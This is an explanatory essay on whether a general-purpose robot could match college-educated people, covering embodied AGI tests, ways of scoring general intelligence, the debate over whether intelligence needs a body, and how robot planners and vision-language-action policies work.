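# Could a general-purpose robot match people across college-level skills?

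## What the question asks

The question is whether one artificial intelligence (AI) system in a robot body, planning and acting for itself, could do what a college-educated person can do in exams, courses, laboratories, workshops and ordinary rooms. A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of physical work in ordinary surroundings, unlike an industrial arm, which repeats one job at one station. AI researchers have long debated how capable such a robot could become, and several have used an educated adult as the standard. The question is empirical, and experts disagree about the answer.

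Much of the debate uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means an AI system that matches human competence across many domains. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for machines "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists his wording among competing definitions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term by using it as the title of a 2005 book. He acknowledges in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that it still has no agreed precise meaning. He compares this to biology, where researchers study viruses even though nobody has a crisp definition of life.

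An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. For example, an agent told to register a student for a course opens the university's website, finds the form and fills it in. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as pictures, text and recordings of robots at work. Engineers then use or adapt it for many robot tasks instead of programming each task by hand.

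To match people across college-level skills, a robot would need both a college-educated mind and a capable body, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. In people the two come together, so a university examines its chemistry students on reaction mechanisms but not on whether they can find the lecture theatre or carry a full flask across a room, which they could do years before they enrolled. A machine with full marks on the same exam might be unable to do either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, warns that human tests can mislead when the test taker is a machine, because they were designed to tell people apart.

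Researchers have also designed tests of schooling that deliberately leave out the body. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) presents a roadmap towards AGI that a group met to draw up at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. One of its seven scenarios puts a virtual student into a real high school class on a large screen. The software must make academic progress at the level of a human student and handle the social life of a classroom, but it receives its textbooks in symbolic form and does not have to interpret video, recognise speech or keep its balance. Hidden staff may do some of that work for it. Another scenario is a household chore that, by the group's estimate, most ten-year-olds can do reliably with a little experience, so a robot that matched a graduate's physical abilities would first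 need skills that no college teaches.

### Three tests that involve a body

Alan Turing's 1950 test involves only conversation, and a machine passes if human judges take it for a person. Three later proposals also involve the physical world.

Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. He would accept that someone had built an AGI once a robot could enrol at a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree", as quoted in *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The test is distinctive because it takes years, with later courses building on earlier ones. The university also sets and marks the work, so the robot's developers cannot choose tasks that suit it. However, Goertzel's sentence doesn't specify a subject. Nursing students need a great deal of practice on patients to graduate, while mathematics students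 hardly need a laboratory, so two robots could both pass and differ enormously in manual skill. The test is also of little use before graduation. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) concedes in general terms that measures of partial progress remain contentious, while a robot with a degree would be a fairly straightforward sign that AGI had been achieved.

The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told *PC World* in July 2007 that he did not expect anyone ever to build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Knoxville group turned the remark into a procedure. The robot starts at the front door. It must knock or ring, explain itself to a householder who has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the developers, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to that person's taste and serve it in another room. It may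 ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also list complications that a good guest would handle without thinking: noticing that this is the wrong house, avoiding the pets, and realising that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not. MIRI's shorter version, in which the robot finds the machine and works out the buttons, leaves out the householder and therefore most of the social difficulty.

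The coffee test adds an unfamiliar room where nobody has laid out the task, so the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". The participant who proposed it, writing in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap Meeting*, thought of it as a *pons asinorum* for machines with bodies. The phrase is an old nickname for an early theorem in Euclid that showed which pupils were ready to go on, so he meant the test as a threshold more than a final goal. The group also believed that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That seems too confident, because a company with enough money could train a robot on thousands of kitchens and little else. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) makes the general objection that success at one common human task may well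 show intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, had already proposed a much broader test, the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a sample of jobs from his article, including geographer, financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, home health aide, roofer's helper, dishwasher and housekeeping cleaner, a job that includes the coffee test as one small part. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture at Stanford, Nilsson (2008) drew the sample from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs. If machines could do 300 out of 1,500, the score would be a fifth. Neither of the other tests gives a running score like this. Nilsson later relaxed the test so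 that machines only had to be able to do the work, even if employers hadn't replaced anyone, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

His test fits the college question imperfectly, because many of the jobs need no degree and others need years of experience on top of one. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* points out that the test also measures human-level performance more than generality, since a thousand specialised machines could raise the score even if none of them could do two jobs. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs.

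MIRI ranks the three tests by apparent difficulty, with making coffee the easiest, earning a degree harder and employment the hardest. This order makes sense for people, but it holds for machines only if the same tasks are hard for them. A system that was good at academic work but clumsy in a kitchen would meet much of the degree requirement before it could make coffee.

### Four groups of college-level skills

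A college-level skill is something people expect a college graduate to be able to do, whether written, practical or social. Adams and colleagues warn that researchers easily end up with tasks that suit the limits of their own test bed. To guard against this, they listed fourteen areas of human competence. Four broader groups are enough for the college question, and a second-year biology student uses skills from all four in a single week.

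On Monday evening, a student finishes a statistics assignment on her laptop. This is written and screen-based work, a group that also includes exams, essays and programming. In all of these, both the material and the result are text or images.

Learning new material over months is a separate group of skills because already knowing a subject doesn't prove an ability to learn it. A student can follow the ninth genetics lecture of the term because she remembers the third, along with a mistake that a tutor corrected in week five. A machine that has absorbed every genetics textbook before term starts can get top marks in the course without learning anything from it.

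On Wednesday afternoon she works with her hands. She spreads bacteria across a plate of jelly with a wire loop. She has to heat the loop in a flame to sterilise it, let it cool so that it doesn't kill the cells, and draw it over the jelly lightly enough not to tear the surface. Clinics, workshops and studios involve comparable manual tasks.

On Friday she and a classmate carry a folding table down a crowded corridor to set up a room for a student society. They make way for people coming towards them and decide who goes through the door first, mostly without speaking. The ability to move among people and cooperate with them rarely appears on a transcript, but a student without it would struggle to get through the week.

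The three tests differ in how well they cover these groups. The college test involves all four, though the amount of handwork depends on the subject. The coffee test concentrates on handling things and dealing with people in their own homes, and includes no written work. The employment test covers writing, handwork and cooperation very widely but checks learning over months only indirectly, because a machine could start the job already trained.

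### Three ambiguities

Two people can agree on every fact about today's robots and still give opposite answers, because the words "match people" leave three things open.

The robot could be compared with an average graduate or with the best expert in each field. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* sets the bar at the average human. In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Nielsen (2023) defends a similar bar on practical grounds, arguing that anyone deciding whether to use an AI system should compare it with the average performance of unaided people, not with the best person or with perfection. Goertzel prefers the term "human-capable" to "human-level", because computers passed people at arithmetic long ago and any machine that catches up everywhere else will be far ahead in some respects. By "human-capable" he means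 at least as good as people in every major respect. Under this definition, brilliance in one area can't make up for a serious weakness in another, so a robot that writes good essays but handles test tubes badly could fail to qualify.

The highest bar, matching the best people in every field, is also flawed because no person meets it. MIRI's essay considers giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a long list, but suggests that probably no single human could pass them all. A machine that fell short of this bar might therefore still match any individual graduate.

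A second ambiguity is what counts as one machine. MIRI imagines a team building a "Kludge AI" by joining many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI denies it general intelligence because it would not necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another, or to handle a problem that none of its parts was built for. Adams and colleagues see the same risk in any test made up of a long list of tasks, since someone could write a separate program for each and add a switch to choose between them. They do not rule out that human intelligence works in a similar way. In his Stanford lecture, Nilsson asked whether some combination of game playing, speech recognition, expert judgment and other abilities would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

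A robot that uses one part to plan and another to move its arm can still count as one system. A better criterion than the number of parts is whether the robot can take on a new task without anyone reprogramming it, which is one of the requirements Adams and colleagues adopted. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, failed this test because moving it to health care would have required substantial reprogramming. The biology student's robot classmate would meet it if Tuesday's lecture could change what the robot does on Wednesday. For example, if it hears that a strain of bacteria is unusually sensitive to heat, it should let the loop cool for longer without an engineer programming the change.

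The remaining ambiguity, between doing something once and doing it dependably, probably misleads people most often. Suppose a robot gets each step of a twenty-step laboratory exercise right 95 per cent of the time and cannot repair a mistake. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing the exercise is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With a success rate of 99 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, but a film of one successful run would not show the difference.

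Preparation can make a robot seem more capable than it is. MIRI's essay notes that Google's driverless cars relied on precise maps made in advance, a shortcut that an AI scientist in the 1960s might not have considered when imagining what such a car would prove. Adams and colleagues complain that if researchers do not specify the agent, the task and the surroundings, they may produce a convincing demonstration that others find very hard to repeat. They say nearly every AI project with a physical or simulated body had been a one-off of this kind. Their standard for making coffee was a ten-year-old who, after a week of practice in various homes, could do it in the vast majority of houses.

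The question can be read loosely, as whether several machines could each do one impressive thing once, or so strictly that no human would meet the standard. Under the reading closest to what a degree stands for, which lies between these, one system would have to perform dependably in all four groups of skills, at the level of an ordinary graduate of the relevant field. It would not need to hold every degree at once, since no graduate does. Because students also drop things and misread instructions, a dependable robot could make mistakes, but only about as often as a graduate would over many attempts, in rooms nobody has prepared for it and without remote control.

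## How general intelligence is defined and scored, and whether it needs a body

A robot might fail to earn a degree because of poor memory, poor eyesight or clumsy hands, and the failure alone would not show which. Several research groups have therefore divided general intelligence into separate abilities that testers can score one at a time. Most left out physical abilities, for reasons directly relevant to whether a robot could match people across college-level skills.

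### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their measure of this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of mental abilities, which has shaped almost every major IQ test of recent decades. The theory comes from more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many kinds of test and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. It places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

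The group derived ten broad abilities from this theory and weighted each at 10 per cent, so a total score of 100 per cent means AGI. They then scored two of OpenAI's language models.

| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing, spelling | 6 | 10 |
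| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
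| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost most of its points on things that people hardly notice themselves doing. Graders tested memory storage by asking the models to recall things from the day before, such as the name of a person they had met or the ending of a draft novel they had read, and neither model scored any points. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what another person believes, but none for adaptation. The group illustrates adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which players aren't told the rule for sorting the cards. They hear only whether each move was right, and have to notice when the rule changes.

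Both models are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues list no system newer than GPT-5 on the definition's website, so the models of 2026 have no official score. Anyone can produce an unofficial score, because the definition consists of descriptions of tasks that people can grade by hand, though two people grading this way may disagree.

A "well-educated adult" is also a lower standard than it sounds. One physics question asks for the net force on a 2-kilogram object moving at a constant 3 metres per second (the answer is zero), and the calculus example would suit a first university course. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents mastery of the things tested, not a college degree, so a machine could reach 100 per cent without knowing enough chemistry to pass a third-year exam.

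"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch, in order to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. It still tests some knowledge about movement. One sample question shows a suitcase and asks which path the zip should follow to close it. GPT-5 scored zero on the group of visual reasoning questions that includes this one. A machine with no hands could therefore get full marks, but only if it knew roughly what hands should do. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all work better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. A robot that matches people across college-level skills falls somewhere between the two, because it needs hands but doesn't have to put anyone out of a job.

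Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that it exists in people or in machines. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Her argument is a stronger objection to the single total than to the ten separate scores. A bigger worry about the scores is that the theory behind them describes which abilities go together in people. Someone who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 could do calculus without being able to remember earlier conversations.

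### What an average can hide

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and the journalist Laura Hiscott took its scores as a sign that AI was already halfway to AGI. They argued that the rest of the way would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Whether 57 per cent is really halfway depends on how one combines the ten scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean. With each ability marked out of 100, GPT-5's calculation is

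(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57.

In an ordinary average, GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers its total by ten points, and strong results elsewhere make up for it. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes GPT-5's overall score zero, however high its mathematics score is.

The geometric mean, by contrast, is too sensitive to small changes in very low scores. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 10 out of 100, which would still be very poor, its arithmetic mean would rise by one point to 58, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49.

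Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise in a family of averages that contains both. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. Fourati calculated M for values of p from −1 to 1 and averaged the results. He started from a slightly higher total for GPT-5, 58 per cent. This fell to 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at p = 0 and almost zero at −0.5 and −1. Averaged over the range, GPT-5 scored 24 per cent and GPT-4 scored 7 per cent.

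Marking the models down like this can be well defended, because mental abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, a limited working memory holds back reasoning. A student with a talent for algebra would get little use from it by her second year if she forgot every lecture by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, warning that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

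Fourati also cites results from other tests as evidence. In 2025, versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Those results are closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a different reasoning test, close to its score of 7. This evidence is thin because it covers only two models, each on a different test. Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody has shown that their memory improved to match.

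The precise figure of 24 deserves little weight because it depends on an arbitrary constant. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero rather than 16, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor value equivalent to one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, the same GPT-5 results would give a geometric mean of about 39 per cent and an overall score of about 36.

Strict averages also give odd results for people. A profoundly deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put her general intelligence at zero. Nearly everyone would score zero on something if abilities were divided finely enough. The same problem arises within a single ability. Fourati shows that GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 to 19 under a weighted geometric mean of its component skills, because one of them, adaptation, is zero.

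A pass mark for each ability avoids most of this. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that a system should reach a given level only if it clears a threshold in every family of abilities, with its worst result in each family counting as its score there. Many degree programmes similarly require students to pass every compulsory course, however well they do in the others. This model suits the college question better, although someone still has to decide which abilities are compulsory. Requiring a high total partly has the same effect. Khoja's own forecast uses a threshold of 95 and gives a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by the end of 2028. Because each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, a system would need at least half marks in every ability to reach that total.

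### Levels, requirements and a formula

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a looser scheme two years earlier. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Level 1, "emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "competent", means at least as good as the median skilled adult. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for the higher levels as the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and better than every human. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 as general systems, but judged them competent at some narrower tasks such as short essays and simple coding.

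The words "skilled adult" make this a harder test than the one Hendrycks and colleagues devised. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, a robot that handled bacterial cultures would have to match people who have learned to do it, which is close to what a degree in biology implies. But the scheme requires this performance only on most cognitive tasks, so a system could fail many and keep its level. It must still be able to learn new skills, because Morris and colleagues treat that as a prerequisite for generality.

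The levels are less useful for measurement. Scientific American points out that the scheme does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do to count as general rather than narrow, or how to set the human standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the AI researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and that they proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their scale would suit robots better, since a machine that can cook, clean and carry but cannot sew is neither narrow nor fully general.

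*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, answers part of this criticism. It lists ten mental faculties, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of people each machine outperforms on each faculty. So far this is a plan, illustrated with three imaginary systems. A machine that beat the sample's median would not necessarily match a typical college graduate, because the sample includes everyone from school leavers to professors.

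The two groups disagree about tools. Engineers often give a model a very long text at the start of each task because it lacks lasting memory, and attach a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long texts fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, as long as the people in the comparison had the same ones. Their rule seems fairer to a robot student, since human students take notes too. But notes are a poor substitute for experience in a workshop, where a student has no time to consult them when a piece of wood slips under the saw.

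An older approach uses no scores. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* adapts two lists by the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray, one of eight characteristics of an intelligent agent's situation and one of twelve requirements for its design. Three items matter particularly for a student. New tasks must not require reprogramming, learning must be incremental and online (bit by bit, while the agent works), and the agent's existence must be long-term and continual.

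Laird and Wray originally called for a fixed structure that served every task. The Knoxville group revised this requirement to let a system reorganise itself, even drastically, as long as it did so without a programmer's help. A model that its company retrains and replaces every few months does not meet this requirement, however much more each new version knows. Laird and Wray also warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others. If they are right, a system with 57 points might have to be rebuilt before it could earn the remaining 43, so it may be wrong to think of it as halfway there. Khoja and Hiscott's optimism assumes that such rebuilding will mostly be unnecessary.

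At the far end of abstraction, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, one that assumed no particular senses or body. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The formula defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected reward, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment.

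Nobody can run this as a test, because the number of environments is infinite and mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate K in every case. A tester could at best try a sample of environments and estimate. The weighting also makes the measure awkward for the college question. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and a teaching laboratory full of glassware and students would take a very long program to describe, so it would count for very little.

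### Does a mind need a body?

Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but that AGI does not require it. They allow that a machine might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that handling objects would remain hard for machines. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

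Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that this was a mistake. "Embodiment" usually means having a body that senses and acts on its surroundings. Part of their argument is that language describes the world selectively and leaves out most of what everyone already knows. For example, a speaker can explain that bananas of a certain colour are fine to eat, but the explanation ultimately rests on people having eaten such bananas without coming to harm. On this view, a system that knows only words can explain them only with other words and has no experience to ground their meaning.

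They also argue that planning cannot be separated from physical detail. A route through a building is feasible only if the doorways are high enough and the floor can bear the weight, and both conditions depend on the body making the trip. They reject the view that such matters belong to robotics and that "intelligence" should refer only to abstract thought, because the same argument would exclude vision and language. Earlier generations of AI researchers did concentrate on abstract reasoning, and found that leaving out the physical detail also left out much of the difficulty.

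The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related argument about the quantity of data. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large language model had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry some 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes alone, roughly fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for learning how the physical world behaves.

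The comparison is striking, but it proves less than it seems to. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children who are born blind still learn to talk and reason. More importantly, a machine can get visual data from a camera or a library of videos without having a body at all. Tan and Jaiswal themselves observe that LeCun's work on world models, which predict what will happen next in a scene, says little or nothing about embodiment as a requirement. So his argument supports training on more than text, and leaves open whether the learner has to move. (It also leaves out touch, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks regards as essential to dexterity.)

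One of LeCun's predictions has already failed. In 2022 he said that no text explained that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a far more powerful language model would never learn this. GPT-4, released the following year, correctly answered a question about it. Evidently, either people have written down more physical common sense than he supposed, or a model can infer it from what they did write.

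### What bodiless models have shown

Research mathematics provides the strongest evidence that a system can reason at a high level without a body. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another co-author of the 2025 definition and a sceptic about claims of AGI, acknowledges in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models have in some cases correctly solved open problems in mathematics. Models trained largely on text and images can evidently do more than repeat what people have written.

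Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, go further and declare that AGI has arrived. They regard the demand for a body as a prejudice that people apply only to machines. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

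Philosophers who discussed the article on the same site thought this argument was too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then object that including movement among those tasks is biased towards humans. Researchers who write definitions also disagree about whether movement belongs there. Burnell and colleagues list motor control as a form of output, alongside speech and typing, but give no detail on touch. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude both motor control and touch. Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body. Hawking had also moved about normally throughout his childhood and student years, so his case shows that a mind can survive the loss of movement, but not whether it could have formed without any.

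Marcus rejects the conclusion of Chen and colleagues on other grounds, arguing that even impressive success at individual tasks is not enough to show general intelligence. The mathematics does not strictly refute Tan and Jaiswal either, since they accept that a machine can acquire many single abilities without a body and deny only that general intelligence can emerge that way. But their position has become harder to test. They describe AGI as a subjective judgement and expect most careful researchers to withhold it until a robot has coped with the real world for an extended period, so a system without a body could not qualify, whatever it proved.

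A better reply for the defenders of embodiment is that these models depend on bodies indirectly. People with bodies wrote the text and took the photographs used in training, so what a model learns about hot pans comes from people who have touched them. This may well be true, but it would mean only that somebody's body had to supply the experience, not that the learner needs a body of its own.

### Becoming intelligent and doing the work

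Much of the dispute mixes the claim that an agent needs a body to become intelligent with the claim that it needs one to do certain work.

The first claim is a theory about learning. The evidence has turned against its strongest form, that intelligence can't develop without physical experience, because systems without bodies now reason at a level few people reach. A weaker form remains plausible, in which physical experience is necessary for particular kinds of knowledge, such as how hard to press or when a screw is about to strip. Even this form may not require a robot. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment allows for a virtual environment, so a simulated body might be enough.

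The second claim, that some tasks require physical action, needs little theory. Nobody can spread bacteria on a plate or change a dressing by writing about it. This matters for the college question because nursing students have to learn to change dressings. A language model's perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would not be evidence of whether it could do this part of the degree. Supporters of Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that AGI has arrived and still agree that no machine could complete the course.

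In what is now called Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning, the reverse of what people tend to assume. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. In his account, animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because humans are not especially good at it.

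The paradox is only a rough tendency. Recognising speech comes easily to people and was hard for computers for decades, yet GPT-5 got full marks for it. The tendency also appears among purely mental skills: GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics but zero for remembering what happened yesterday, which a small child can do. The paradox does not predict when machines will catch up, because how slowly a skill evolved does not show how long engineers will take to reproduce it.

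A machine's exam results are poor evidence of its manual skill. It may learn to explain why acid is added to water, and not the reverse, before it can handle the chemicals. It would then still need a separate system to pick up the bottle.

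## How a robot that plans and acts works

Suppose a student in a teaching laboratory asks a robot for 250 millilitres of salt solution at 0.5 moles per litre. A mole of table salt weighs 58.44 grams, so the robot needs 0.5 × 0.25 × 58.44, or about 7.3 grams. It has to weigh the salt, dissolve it in a beaker with less than 250 millilitres of water, and pour the liquid into a flask marked at 250 millilitres. Then it has to rinse the last of the salt from the beaker into the flask and add water up to the mark.

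The example is imaginary, but robots with the necessary parts exist. According to the website humanoid.guide (2026), the strongest systems are converging on a "two-speed design" that pairs slow reasoning with fast action. A slow planner breaks the request into steps and keeps track of them. A fast policy, which is a learned function, turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A controller then converts those movements into motor forces.

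### Planning the steps

A language model can easily do the arithmetic and list the steps. It has more difficulty telling from camera images whether each step has worked and what should come next. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a planner for this from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. The planner takes in the overall task, the current images and its previous instructions, and writes the next instruction in ordinary words, such as "open the fridge door".

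In the laboratory, the robot would need the list of earlier steps to tell whether it had already added the salt, because a beaker of clear liquid looks the same with or without dissolved salt. π0.7's policy receives at most six past frames from each camera, taken a second apart, which is too short a history to replace the list.

Each step also needs a check, or the robot could deliver a solution of the wrong strength. The balance should show 7.3 grams, the beaker should contain no visible crystals, and the surface of the liquid should be level with the line. If a check fails, the planner has to change the plan to suit the mistake. If the balance shows 7.9 grams, the robot can scoop some salt out. If the robot adds 5 millilitres too much water to the flask, the strength falls to about 0.49 moles per litre. It then has to start again, because pouring some of the liquid off would remove salt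 along with the water.

Physical Intelligence trains its planner partly through coaching. In one case, a person talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The engineers then trained the planner on such sessions so it could give the instructions itself. A laboratory demonstrator could in principle teach a robot a new procedure this way, if the policy could already carry out each instruction.

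But words leave out a lot. "Pick up the flask" does not specify whether to hold it by the neck or the body. Ai and colleagues therefore add a second model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, from several camera angles. It produces new pictures whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds. In *Helix*, a 2025 system from Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, the slow network passes the fast one a list of numbers instead of words. The numbers summarise the scene and the goal. They can carry detail that a short sentence would lose, but an engineer can't read them to find out where a plan went wrong.

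### From images to movements

π0.7's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and puts out movements. Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a model from Google that had already learned from pictures and text. Gemma supplies 4 billion of its roughly 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", generates the movements. The input also includes the current position of every joint, since a camera may not see a bent elbow.

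Before the model uses an image, the system shrinks it to 448 by 448 pixels. If one image covers 60 centimetres of bench, each pixel represents more than a millimetre, which is too coarse for judging whether water has reached the line on a flask. The robot would have to bring one of its wrist cameras close to the flask.

Such a model can produce movements in two common ways. In the first, engineers divide each joint's range into numbered intervals, and the model predicts the numbers one after another as tokens, the units in which language models process text. This fits how the underlying model already works, but it can be slow. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each moment, so 50 moments would take 700 tokens without compression.

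The other way is to generate all the numbers together as continuous values. π0.7 does this by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement. For each training example, the computer takes a recorded movement *a* and a set of random numbers *ε* of the same size, and mixes them:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is all noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and everything the robot observes (*o*), including the instruction. It has to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. Training reduces the squared error of its prediction *v*:

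‖v(x, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

To act, the robot starts with fresh random numbers and repeatedly shifts them a little in the predicted direction. π0.7 takes five such steps. If the random value for one joint is 10 degrees and the right value is 30, the predicted difference is 20, so each step adds 4 degrees and the value goes through 14, 18, 22 and 26 to 30. Diffusion, a closely related method, trains a network to remove noise in stages.

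Starting from noise helps because a task often has several good solutions. If half the human demonstrators reached round the left side of a beaker and half round the right, a network trained to give one best answer might learn the average of the two paths and knock the beaker over. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left and others to the right. Averaging is not always a serious problem, though. Figure trained the 2025 Helix by plain regression, which aims at the average, and reported that it could pick up thousands of unfamiliar household objects.

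π0.7 combines both kinds of output during training. The large network learns to predict compressed action tokens, which gives it a stable training signal, while the action expert reads the large network's internal activity and learns continuous movements by flow matching. The engineers stop the action expert's errors from changing the large network. In Helix, by contrast, Figure let corrections pass from the fast network back into the slow one, so that the two learned to communicate.

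### Why movements come in short bursts

A VLA usually predicts a short run of future movements, called a chunk. π0.7's chunks have 50 steps, and most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 steps a second, so each chunk covers one second. The robot normally performs only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk based on more recent images.

Chunks give a large network time to calculate. If the robot waited for a new calculation before every step, it would move in jerks. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which the arm keeps moving through the previous chunk. A chunk also keeps the movement consistent, since a robot that made a new choice 50 times a second might start round one side of the beaker and then switch to the other.

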